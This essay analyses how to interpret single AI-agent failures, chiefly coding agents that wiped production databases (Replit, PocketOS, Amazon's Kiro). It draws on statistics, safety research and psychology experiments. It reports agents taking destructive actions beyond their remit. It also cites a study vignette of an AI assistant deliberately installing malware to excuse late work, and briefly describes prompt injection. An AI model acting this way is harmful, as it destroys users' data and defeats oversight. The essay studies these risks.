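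Most stories about deleted databases are episodic. They describe a single case, such as Crane's, in which an agent deleted a founder's database in nine seconds. By analogy with Iyengar's results, such stories should lead readers to blame an individual rather than an industry. But readers could also blame the agent, whose written "confession" makes it seem like a character, and then the lesson would apply to everyone who uses that agent and not only to Crane. Iyengar's experiments cannot predict whom readers will blame, because the poverty stories they used had no equivalent of the agent.

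Much of the press treated the Amazon failure as part of a wider problem. Futurism asked whether Amazon was "living under a rock" when it said it had seen no evidence that AI tools made more mistakes. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* took the March outages as a warning to large companies in general, and Elon Musk, according to Rogelberg (2026), responded to the reports with "Proceed with caution". Nolan's article is largely thematic. It opens with Grigorev's loss but soon moves on to Amazon, surveys of programmers and the pressure on companies to adopt AI. Some of this coverage probably went beyond the evidence. If Amazon is right that only one of the March incidents involved AI, and that the AI's part in it was to give bad advice, then headlines about a website brought down by its own AI misled people by overstating AI's role.

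### When the shortcut becomes normal

The anonymous AWS employee was complaining about a habit as much as an accident. Engineers were letting agents fix things without anyone stepping in. The best-known account of how such habits form is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Engineers investigated, concluded that the remaining rubber left a sufficient margin, and accepted a small amount of damage as normal. Later flights came back safely with more damage, and the engineers came to accept more of it, until a joint failed on the cold morning of Challenger's launch.

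Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that NASA's engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, and that those procedures led them to treat each new sign of damage as an accepted risk. An organisation can drift like this without anyone believing they are cutting corners. People also often use the phrase for staff who ignore safety rules and get away with it, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) explains it in roughly that way.

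Willison was summarising a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applied the idea to AI. Rehberger argues that language models do not reliably follow instructions, yet companies let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing bad happens, so companies relax or drop their supervision, reasoning that "it worked last time". His main concern is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. He writes that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. His argument also applies fairly well to accidental deletions, which need no attacker. The developer who lost his working files in September 2026 had seen the same kind of job succeed ten times.

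It is less certain that this happened at Amazon. Vaughan had years of NASA documents and could trace how the amount of damage NASA accepted grew. For Kiro, the evidence is a quotation from one unnamed employee and Amazon's admission, in effect, that peer review for production access had not been mandatory before. Amazon also tightened its rules after a small outage, which NASA did not do after its early warnings. The deleted reference to AI-assisted changes looks more like Vaughan's pattern, but only if the reference was correct.

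### How often organisations fix, restrict or deny

Individual cases cannot show which of these responses is typical. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) tried to find out using 9,705 entries from three public archives of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They used a language model to extract any responses described in one news article per entry. The model identified a response in about 71% of the articles and sorted nearly all of those into 32 types, with up to five labels each. The table gives the range across the three archives for the main groups. The groups overlap because a company can both deny responsibility and withdraw its product.

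| Response reported in the article | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| A court, the police or a regulator acted, or someone sued | 33.5–44.6% |
| Somebody investigated the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Somebody restricted, paused or withdrew the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Somebody paid compensation or limited the product's sale | 12.6–15.8% |
| The responsible organisation denied or avoided the problem | 3.3–4.4% |

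No single category covers fixes. The closest is "incident response and recovery", which includes containing the harm and restoring the service. It appears in about 31% of the classified entries from the AI Incident Database and 28% of those from AIAAIC, the third archive. All these figures include work that was only announced, and the researchers did not check whether it was later done.

The study cannot show how often organisations do nothing. The model returned "No mitigation taken" for 2,803 articles, but some of those do not describe an AI incident. Others may have appeared before the company responded, since the researchers generally used the first article linked to each entry. The press also rarely reports a company's silence or its internal repairs. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect their figure for denial and avoidance to be too low, and the figures for lawsuits and fines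 may be too high. The model's labels seem about as consistent as human ones. In a check of 300 entries, the model agreed with each of two human annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

The more serious problem for the question of one-offs is that the categories describe what an organisation did, not what it blamed. The study's rules reserve "denial" for an organisation that rejects responsibility or refuses to act, and exclude one that disputes technical claims while still making corrections. Amazon disputed that AI had caused the Kiro outage and then introduced peer review, so its response would probably count as a correction. The model that sorted the responses was given only the category names, however, so it might have decided differently. A company that fixes a fault and blames the user could be counted the same way as one that fixes a fault and blames its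 own product. The rate of denial could therefore be low whether companies treat almost every failure as a one-off or hardly any.

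## What a single failure can show statistically

A single deletion can be strong evidence that others will follow or almost no evidence, depending on how many sessions were run and how the person judging it heard about it.

### The same failure seen from inside and outside a firm

In an invented example, agents destroy data in either 1 of every 1,000 sessions or 1 of every 1,000,000, and a manager gives the higher rate a 10% chance. The manager's firm has run 10,000 sessions, and the manager learns that an agent destroyed data in at least one of them.

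At the higher rate, each session has a 0.999 chance of passing without loss. The chance that all 10,000 do so is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005, which leaves a 0.99995 chance of at least one loss. At the lower rate, the same calculation gives 0.00995, or about 1%. The news is therefore about 100 times as likely at the higher rate, a figure that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the manager multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio:

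(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.99995 / 0.00995) ≈ 11.2

Odds of 11.2 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 92%, so one piece of news has made the manager fairly sure of something that had seemed unlikely.

A newspaper reader starts with the same 10% and hears of one failure somewhere among 10 million sessions worldwide. The higher rate would produce about 10,000 failures and the lower rate about ten. At least one failure was nearly certain at either rate, so the reader learns almost nothing and should stay at 10%. The manager's calculation doesn't apply to the reader, because the manager would have been watching those 10,000 sessions whatever happened in them, while the newspaper picked the firm because it had lost data.

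The manager's conclusion is also fragile. Suppose the firm checks its logs and finds exactly one loss. At the higher rate, the firm should have had about ten losses, and the chance of exactly one is about 0.00045. At the lower rate, that chance is 0.0099, so the evidence now favours the lower rate by about 22 to 1.

| What the person knows | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 1,000,000 | A 10% belief in the higher rate becomes |
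|---|---|---|---|
| At least one loss in the firm's 10,000 sessions | 0.99995 | 0.00995 | 92% |
| Exactly one loss in the firm's 10,000 sessions | 0.00045 | 0.0099 | 0.5% |
| At least one loss in 10 million sessions worldwide | Almost 1 | 0.99995 | 10% |

Neither rate fits the firm's log well. A rate of 1 in 10,000, which the example left out, would produce exactly one loss about 37% of the time. A real investigator would consider many rates and settle near 1 in 10,000. But the reversal happens in real cases too, because the sessions that went well are also evidence. Accounts of deletions almost never mention those sessions.

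### "It has always worked for me"

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. After n sessions with no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n sessions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

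Somebody who has run 300 sessions without losing data can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. The developer who lost his working files in September 2026 had seen ten similar jobs succeed. The rule is only rough for so few trials, but an exact calculation puts the upper bound at 26%, so his ten successes could not rule out a failure rate of one in four. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000,000 would take about three million clean sessions, more than one person will ever run.

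Most developers at a company can avoid losing data to an AI agent even when the company loses data often. If 1,000 developers each run 5,000 sessions a year, about 20 every working day, and agents destroy data once in 100,000 sessions, the company will lose data about 50 times a year, or roughly once a week. About 95% of the developers will still get through the year without a loss and can truthfully say that the agent hasn't destroyed their data.

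The rule also assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. A new version of the model or a job with an unfamiliar feature, such as the linked folders in the September case, breaks that assumption. A clean record can also contribute to the normalisation of deviance. Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. "Skip" Bowman*, told the US Congress about a panel that reviewed safety at BP's American refineries after an explosion at Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. The panel wrote that after a long period without accidents, "people can forget to be afraid." If a developer stops reading an agent's commands after a hundred good sessions, later sessions will differ from the ones in the record because nobody is checking the commands.

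### Why a rising count is ambiguous

A count of reported deletions is the product of the number of sessions, the failure rate and the chance that a failure is reported, so the count alone, like a single report, shows little about the failure rate. The invented figures below show four ways the count could rise from ten one year to 40 the next.

| | Sessions | Failure rate | Chance of being reported | Actual losses | Reports |
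|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| More use | 4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| Worse agents | 1 million | 4 in 10,000 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| More publicity | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Safer agents, much more use, less publicity | 16 million | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 800 | 40 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these cases apart. In the final row, the failure rate per session has halved, but eight times as many people lose data. A firm deciding whether to use an agent needs the failure rate, while a regulator worried about total harm may care more about the number of losses.

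The chance of being reported is probably the hardest of the three factors to estimate. It may rise after a famous case, when journalists look for the next one, and fall once deletions are no longer news. Small counts also vary by chance. A rise from two reports one year to five the next may look like a trend, but even if nothing has changed, seven reports over two years will include five or more in the second year more than a fifth of the time.

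### The case for reading a deletion as a one-off

People also delete databases in much the same way. On 31 January 2017, the code-hosting company GitLab lost the live database behind its website, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). A surge in load had left the standby copy of the database out of date, and engineers had to empty the copy's data directory before rebuilding it. After several attempts stalled, an engineer tried to empty the directory again but did so on the primary database by mistake. The engineer stopped the command within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of data, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

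If an agent had typed that command, the incident would resemble the deletions of 2025 and 2026. The engineer mistook the real database for a disposable copy and had enough access to destroy either. The outcome was also worse than at Replit or PocketOS, because some of the data was never recovered. So an agent wiping a database counts against agents only if they make this mistake more often than people doing the same work. Amazon gave no figures for that comparison.

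Differences between firms are another reason to treat a single failure as a one-off. The same habit in an agent does damage only where permissions allow it. A loss at a firm that gives its agents administrator passwords is good evidence about other firms that do the same, but little evidence about the losses to expect at a firm whose agents work only on copies.

### Why copies of one model can fail together

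Other firms can learn more from an AI agent's mistake than from a human error like the one at GitLab, because they may be running the same model. When an engineer empties the wrong directory, a company in another country learns very little about its own engineers.

In an extreme hypothetical case, a hundred firms each face the same confusing situation once. If each firm relies on its own engineer, each engineer has a 1% chance of wiping the wrong database, independently of the others. If all the firms instead use copies of one model, there is a 1% chance that the model has a habit that makes every copy wipe the wrong database. The expected number of losses is one in both cases. But after one engineer makes the mistake, the other 99 firms still each face a 1% risk, whereas after one copy of the model makes it, the other 99 copies are certain to make it too.

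Researchers call heavy reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each institution that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because the institutions all make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated.

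Copies of a language model do not behave quite so uniformly, since the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely their errors match on forecasting questions. Across four families of models, the average correlation between the errors of two copies was 0.679, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

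N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies were thus equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten copies traded in a simulated market, they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

These figures should not be applied to deletions. All the copies answered the same questions, and a hard question can mislead forecasters who have nothing in common. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Agents at different firms also do different jobs, which should make their failures less alike. Engineers are not fully independent either. The command that appeared to stall at GitLab was waiting silently for the primary database, as it normally does,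 but the official documentation did not make this clear, so it could have confused engineers anywhere.

Even a modest correlation means that 10,000 clean sessions with one model on similar jobs count as fewer than 10,000 independent trials, so the true upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the rule of three gives. Failures may also arrive in clusters, for instance after an update, so a quiet year is a poor guide to whether one is coming. But if a developer trains a bad habit out of a model, every firm that installs the new version gets the improvement, whereas GitLab could retrain only its own staff.

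A firm with tight permissions may be right that it would not have lost its database, but it has much less reason to think its copy of the model would not have attempted the deletion.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

Attempts that do no damage are far more common than disasters, so they could in principle give an early warning. Safety managers have long relied on a version of this idea, the accident triangle. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes how later writers added layers and changed the ratios. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

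*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) sets out the main objections to the triangle. Manuele argued that lesser accidents often give no warning of fatal ones, because the two have different causes. Rebbitt pointed out that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check his ratio. Taxis and colleagues looked for a fixed ratio in healthcare and found none.

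Yorio and Moore then tested the idea on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012, checking whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Before adjustment, each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 6.63 times the odds of a later fatal accident, and each additional injury that led to lost working days with 10% higher odds. Much of this association was due to exposure, because large mines have more people working for longer and therefore more of every kind of accident. Once the researchers controlled for hours worked and for the other types of incident, the multiplier for disabling injuries fell to 1.37, and less serious injuries no longer clearly predicted deaths.

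Reportable events in which nobody was hurt, such as roof falls, fires and failures of hoisting equipment, still predicted deaths after the adjustment, though each raised the odds by only 2%. Any of these events could easily have killed someone. Lesser injuries, which did more harm, did not predict deaths. This result fits the triangle badly but may be useful for agents. A plausible explanation is that whether a small event shares a cause with a large one matters more than how serious the small event was. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of mine data, concludes that the triangle can be applied to individual mines, but with significant caveats.

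BP's experience at Texas City shows how a fall in one kind of accident can mislead a company about another kind with different causes. BP had greatly reduced personal injuries, such as those from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and according to Bowman it mistook this for evidence that its refineries were safe from explosions. Preventing slips does nothing about the leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other problems that cause explosions.

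For deleted databases, the most informative small failures are probably the commands that a safeguard blocks. A blocked attempt to wipe a production database starts from the same mistake as a successful one, so a firm can estimate fairly well how much it relies on the safeguard by logging blocked attempts and dividing by the number of sessions. This rate is a poor guide to disasters that start differently, since it could fall to zero while an agent still sends customers' records to the wrong company.

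### What close study of one event can add

Organisations often have to decide what to do after a single event, when there are too few events to count. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways they cope. They can experience the event more richly, by examining more of its details and considering more than one interpretation, or they can simulate experience, by working out what nearly happened or could have happened.

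GitLab's accidental deletion of its data is a single case, so it can't show how often engineers make such mistakes, but it did expose lasting faults in the company's backups. When the engineers tried to restore the data, they found that the daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of a database program. The system had been emailing error messages, but the receiving server had been rejecting them. GitLab had also never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough. These faults were not chance events. The backup would have failed again the next night, and on any other server with the same set-up, so the engineers needed no further cases to know that it was broken.

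Close study of a single failure can also show what else could have happened. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had made manually about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated test. Without it, the company would have lost almost 24 hours of data. Because that copy existed by chance, the actual loss makes GitLab's backup system look more reliable than it was.

Investigators can take simulation further with AI agents than with people. If the logs are good enough, a developer can recreate the situation just before the mistake and run the same model in it a hundred times. If the model deletes the database in 40 of those runs, the original failure was not a fluke. The developer can then change one detail, such as the database's name or the wording of the task, and see whether the deletions become less frequent. Kaya and colleagues did something similar with their artificial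 shop, although they built the situation themselves rather than reconstructing a real loss.

March and colleagues do not promise that either method produces the truth. They distinguish reliability, roughly whether people come to agree on an interpretation, from validity, whether the interpretation is correct, and an organisation can achieve reliability without validity. A detailed and persuasive account of one deletion may still give too much weight to whatever the investigators happened to look at. It also cannot show how often such deletions happen in real use. If the model deleted the data in forty of a hundred replays, we would learn what it tends to do in that situation, but not how often real users put it there.

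## Experiments on what people conclude from one failure or near miss

Most people who hear about a deleted database will never see its logs, so they have to guess how far the story applies to other systems. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people make such guesses. Several suggest that news of one AI failure noticeably changes what people expect of other AI systems, sometimes by more than it should, which is evidence against the idea that people tend to treat these failures as one-offs. The better evidence for complacency comes from research on near misses, most of it about hurricanes and space missions.

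### One algorithm's failure and the next algorithm

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered experiments, with 3,724 participants, that compared what people conclude from an algorithm's failure with what they conclude from a person's. One experiment used a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state had an algorithm recalculate it. Some of the 205 participants read that version, and others read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Everyone then rated how likely another algorithm or another person doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

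On average, participants gave the Kentucky algorithm 5.32 and the Kentucky person 4.84. This gap of about half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations, is fairly small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a random reader of the other version about 60% of the time. But the gap appeared repeatedly, including among people who had trained or worked in technology.

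| Failure that participants read about | Rating of the next algorithm | Rating of the next person |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits (online workers) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security (representative US sample) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks (people in technology) | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits, with the usual error rate given | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits again, in a later experiment | 5.28 | 4.39 |
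| The same, plus a note that the algorithms or people have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues call the effect algorithmic transference. They distinguish it from algorithm aversion, the finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015 that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Transference concerns a different system, one that has not failed.

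The proposed explanation is outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see other groups as more uniform than one's own. In the first unemployment experiment, participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this work in different states were likely to be. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the transference. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no detectable difference. The later experiment tested the explanation more directly. When participants read that states hire different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common, the gap between algorithm and person nearly disappeared, which a general dislike of algorithms would not explain.

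These experiments are limited as evidence about single failures. Every participant read about a failure of some kind, so the ratings don't show how much the story changed anyone's views. The failures were also bigger than a single mistake. In the unemployment experiments, a state review had found that most of the calculations were wrong. After that, it is reasonable to expect trouble from a similar algorithm elsewhere, but one wiped database provides much less evidence of how an agent behaves.

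Whether people "overgeneralize", as the paper's subtitle puts it, depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues argue that government agencies buy their algorithms from various contractors or build their own, so two states' systems probably have little in common. The intuition that "they're all the same" could therefore be wrong about benefit calculators in Arkansas and Kentucky. It could be largely right about two copies of Claude Code, because thousands of firms may run coding agents on the same model.

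The effect also appeared when participants considered a hypothetical decision about their own lives. In an experiment with 201 people who had or were expecting children, those who read about an algorithm miscalculating family benefits in Michigan said they would be less likely to apply if their own state used one. They averaged 3.97 on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply, compared with 2.93 for those who read about a person.

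Human oversight removed the effect in another experiment. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, participants rated an algorithm in Ohio at 5.39 if it made the final decision and 4.30 if it assisted a person who made the decision. The lower rating was about the same as the 4.60 they gave a person working alone after another person had failed. People may be wrong to find oversight reassuring. Alexey Grigorev, for example, read his agent's explanation of the destroy command and let it go ahead.

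### The AI double standard

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) report two preregistered experiments on immoral behaviour, which they distinguish from error. In the first, 720 participants read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that the damage would excuse its own late work, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it installed ordinary software and the day went normally. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human personal assistants, were in general to do various immoral things.

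The second experiment, with 684 participants, kept the story but named the assistant Ezal and described it as either an AI or a human. This time participants rated AIs in general and humans in general, again on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher score meant the group seemed more likely to behave immorally.

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Difference |
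|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of the whole occupation, whether the assistant was human or AI. The effect looked somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, one AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs in general, but one human's sabotage had no detectable effect on the reputation of humanity.

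Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. Ratings of AIs did change more than ratings of humans, but even after reading about a saboteur AI, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally. The larger change may also be reasonable. People have met many humans and know that some are dishonest, so one more bad colleague should barely change their view. They have far less experience of AIs, and under Bayes' rule the same evidence should usually move an uncertain belief further than a settled one. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack the experience to have stable moral views of AI, and also that AIs seem alike, but they did not test either explanation.

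The two papers partly disagree. Longoni and colleagues found that participants generalised more from algorithms than from people even when both did the same narrow job, whereas Manoli and colleagues found no clear difference until they widened the group to all humans and all AIs. Manoli and colleagues also changed other things between their experiments, including the name and whether participants rated both groups, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Sabotage also differs from incompetence, because an assistant who plants malicious software has a motive that other assistants might share.

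Generalising from a failure is different from blaming somebody for it. Longoni and colleagues cite Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people responded less negatively to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused harm. Someone who reads about a wiped database could therefore forgive the company whose agent wiped it and still trust other companies' agents less.

### Mistakes that look easy to avoid

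Wiping the wrong database looks like a beginner's mistake, but an engineer at GitLab made it too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied how people react when an AI fails at something they find easy. The researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, in the version available in August 2023. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy.

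Other participants then predicted ChatGPT's performance, with small payments for accuracy. They put its chance of answering correctly at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, as if problems that are harder for humans were also harder for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. To see how people learn from one result, they asked participants for a prediction on a hard problem, showed them ChatGPT's answer to a different problem, and asked for the prediction again.

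A wrong answer lowered the prediction more if the problem was one that people find easy. The estimated effect was 0.076 percentage points for each point of difficulty. The easy problems that ChatGPT failed had stumped about 9% of people and the hard ones 77%, so failing an easy problem cost it roughly five percentage points more:

(77.0 − 9.1) × 0.076 ≈ 5.2

A separate group who predicted a human's results made an even larger distinction, of about 11 points. This distinction makes sense for a human, because somebody who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one too, but it didn't make sense for ChatGPT, whose mistakes were unrelated to how hard people find a problem.

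The same habit can make people too confident. A correct answer to a hard problem raised predictions about 13 points more than a correct answer to an easy one, so in this experiment impressive successes changed participants' predictions more than embarrassing failures did. Someone who has watched an agent write difficult code might likewise assume it can tell a test database from a live one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

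Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. They selected pairs of real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the same question. Parents rated both answers in a pair as equally useless, but one misunderstanding was easier for a person to imagine making. For example, an answer to "Which car seat brand should I buy?" might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend baby food. (The example is theirs, for illustration.)

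About 450 parents or expectant parents saw the reasonable mistakes, and a similar number saw the strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more. When participants were then offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, later used it (roughly six and 15 people), so there is little evidence on actual use. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the parents who rejected the chatbot were probably giving up a good tool because its mistakes looked odd.

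A newer experiment did not find the same pattern in what people would pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw diagrams. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

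Participants who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a gap that chance could explain. People who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less when the tool failed five times on easy diagrams, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis. This may be because people learn, as they hear more about AI, that it fails in odd places. Failures on easy diagrams also lowered what participants said they expected from AI, even though they did not clearly lower the bids.

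Under the bidding rules, the best bid was the 50-cent reward multiplied by the probability of success. A bid of 27 cents therefore implies a success rate of 54%, from people who had just seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten. A bid of 21 cents implies 42%, from people who had seen it succeed half the time. Participants seem to have undervalued a tool that failed once, and then given fairly little weight to how often it failed. But they may instead have bid low because they disliked gambling, or because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted their own skill. No group saw a perfect record, so the experiment cannot show how much the first failure lowered bids.

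Presenting an AI as humanlike may make projection worse. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. Humans were better at one type of problem and the AI at the other, so it was best to split the work. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. When it was described as a "black box", only 15% did. People might also project more onto an agent that claims to have panicked, as Replit's did, but Dreyfuss and Raux did not test that.

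### Near misses that feel like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance had helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the manager of the successful mission, and differently from the manager whose mission failed.

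This is a form of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker could have known. A result is some evidence of a decision's quality, especially when an observer knows little else. But luck also helps determine whether a mistake ends in a near miss or a failure, and managers deserve no credit for luck. A company that keeps its data because somebody happened to copy it that afternoon may have the same backup arrangements as one that loses everything. If its managers rate those arrangements as a success, they have no reason to fix them, which is one way the normalisation of deviance can begin.

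Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near-miss information affects people's decisions. In one experiment, all participants received the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to the paper's supplement. In another, students were paid to make daily operating decisions and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

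Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants behaved this way because they had lowered their estimates of the risk. Some lowering would be reasonable, since surviving a danger is some evidence that the danger is small, just as a run of clean sessions is some evidence that an agent is reliable. Their analysis suggests that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, a manager could quote the correct failure rate and still act as though it were lower, and a better statistic alone might not make that manager more careful.

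The effect can reverse when people see how close the disaster came. Researchers call a near miss "resilient" when people see it as a disaster that did not occur, and "vulnerable" when they see it as one that almost happened. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as resilient underestimate later dangers and take fewer precautions, while those who see it as vulnerable take more. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

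An honest account of PocketOS could support either reading. A writer could report that an agent deleted the database and the hosting company restored it within days, or that for more than a day the founder did not know whether any recent copy survived. If the hurricane results carry over, the first version would make readers less inclined to check their own backups than if they had never heard the story, and the second would make them more inclined. This is a guess, because no experiment on these near-miss effects used an AI agent.

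AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" that people more often find near misses reassuring than alarming. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes a separate study of floods and hurricanes that supports this. Both professional risk experts and the general public took fewer precautions after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) quotes Dillon as saying that people may acknowledge the role of chance and still come to see a good outcome as "more of a sure thing".

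The evidence is not "unequivocal", though. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of real evacuations. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran followed. Dow and Cutter found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who had escaped Bertha would ignore the warnings about Fran. People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures a person's tendency to find near misses reassuring or alarming.

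Organisations may be able to change that tendency. Design World reports that researchers including Peter Madsen studied anomalies recorded during NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, staff were more likely to recognise near misses and use them to make improvements when NASA's leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. Because this was not an experiment, something other than the leaders' message may explain the difference.

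People are sometimes right to be reassured by a near miss. Jason Lemkin recovered his data through a feature Replit had built for undoing changes, whereas GitLab relied on a copy that happened to exist. Before deciding how worried to be, a firm would need to find out whether the same means of recovery would be available next time.

### Why people might both overreact and underreact

None of these experiments measures both effects in the same people, so explaining how they fit together is partly inference. The simplest difference is whether harm occurred. Participants in the benefits studies read about people who lost money or care, while a near miss by definition ends without serious harm. Dillon and Tinsley tested this directly by varying the outcome of a mission, and the ratings changed with it. This difference could explain why a wiped database causes less alarm once it is recovered, but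 not why Amazon called the Kiro outage user error, since that outage did disrupt a service.

People may also be judging different things. Someone can consistently believe that AI agents are unreliable and that their own database is safe if it has good backups. In most of the transference experiments, people judged another system, while in the near-miss experiments they chose a precaution or a risk. However, parents who read about a failed algorithm in Michigan became less willing to apply for benefits in their own state, so a failure elsewhere can affect what people plan to do at home. Those parents did not have a system that they had chosen themselves and would have to defend or replace.

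A third explanation is that having a stake in a system makes people complacent. This is plausible for a company that sells an agent or a developer who saves hours by using one, but the experiments give it little support so far. NASA staff and students judged an imaginary manager's near miss generously although they had nothing to gain from it, so people can be complacent without a personal stake. A proper test would give only some participants a stake in the system, then show everyone the same failure.

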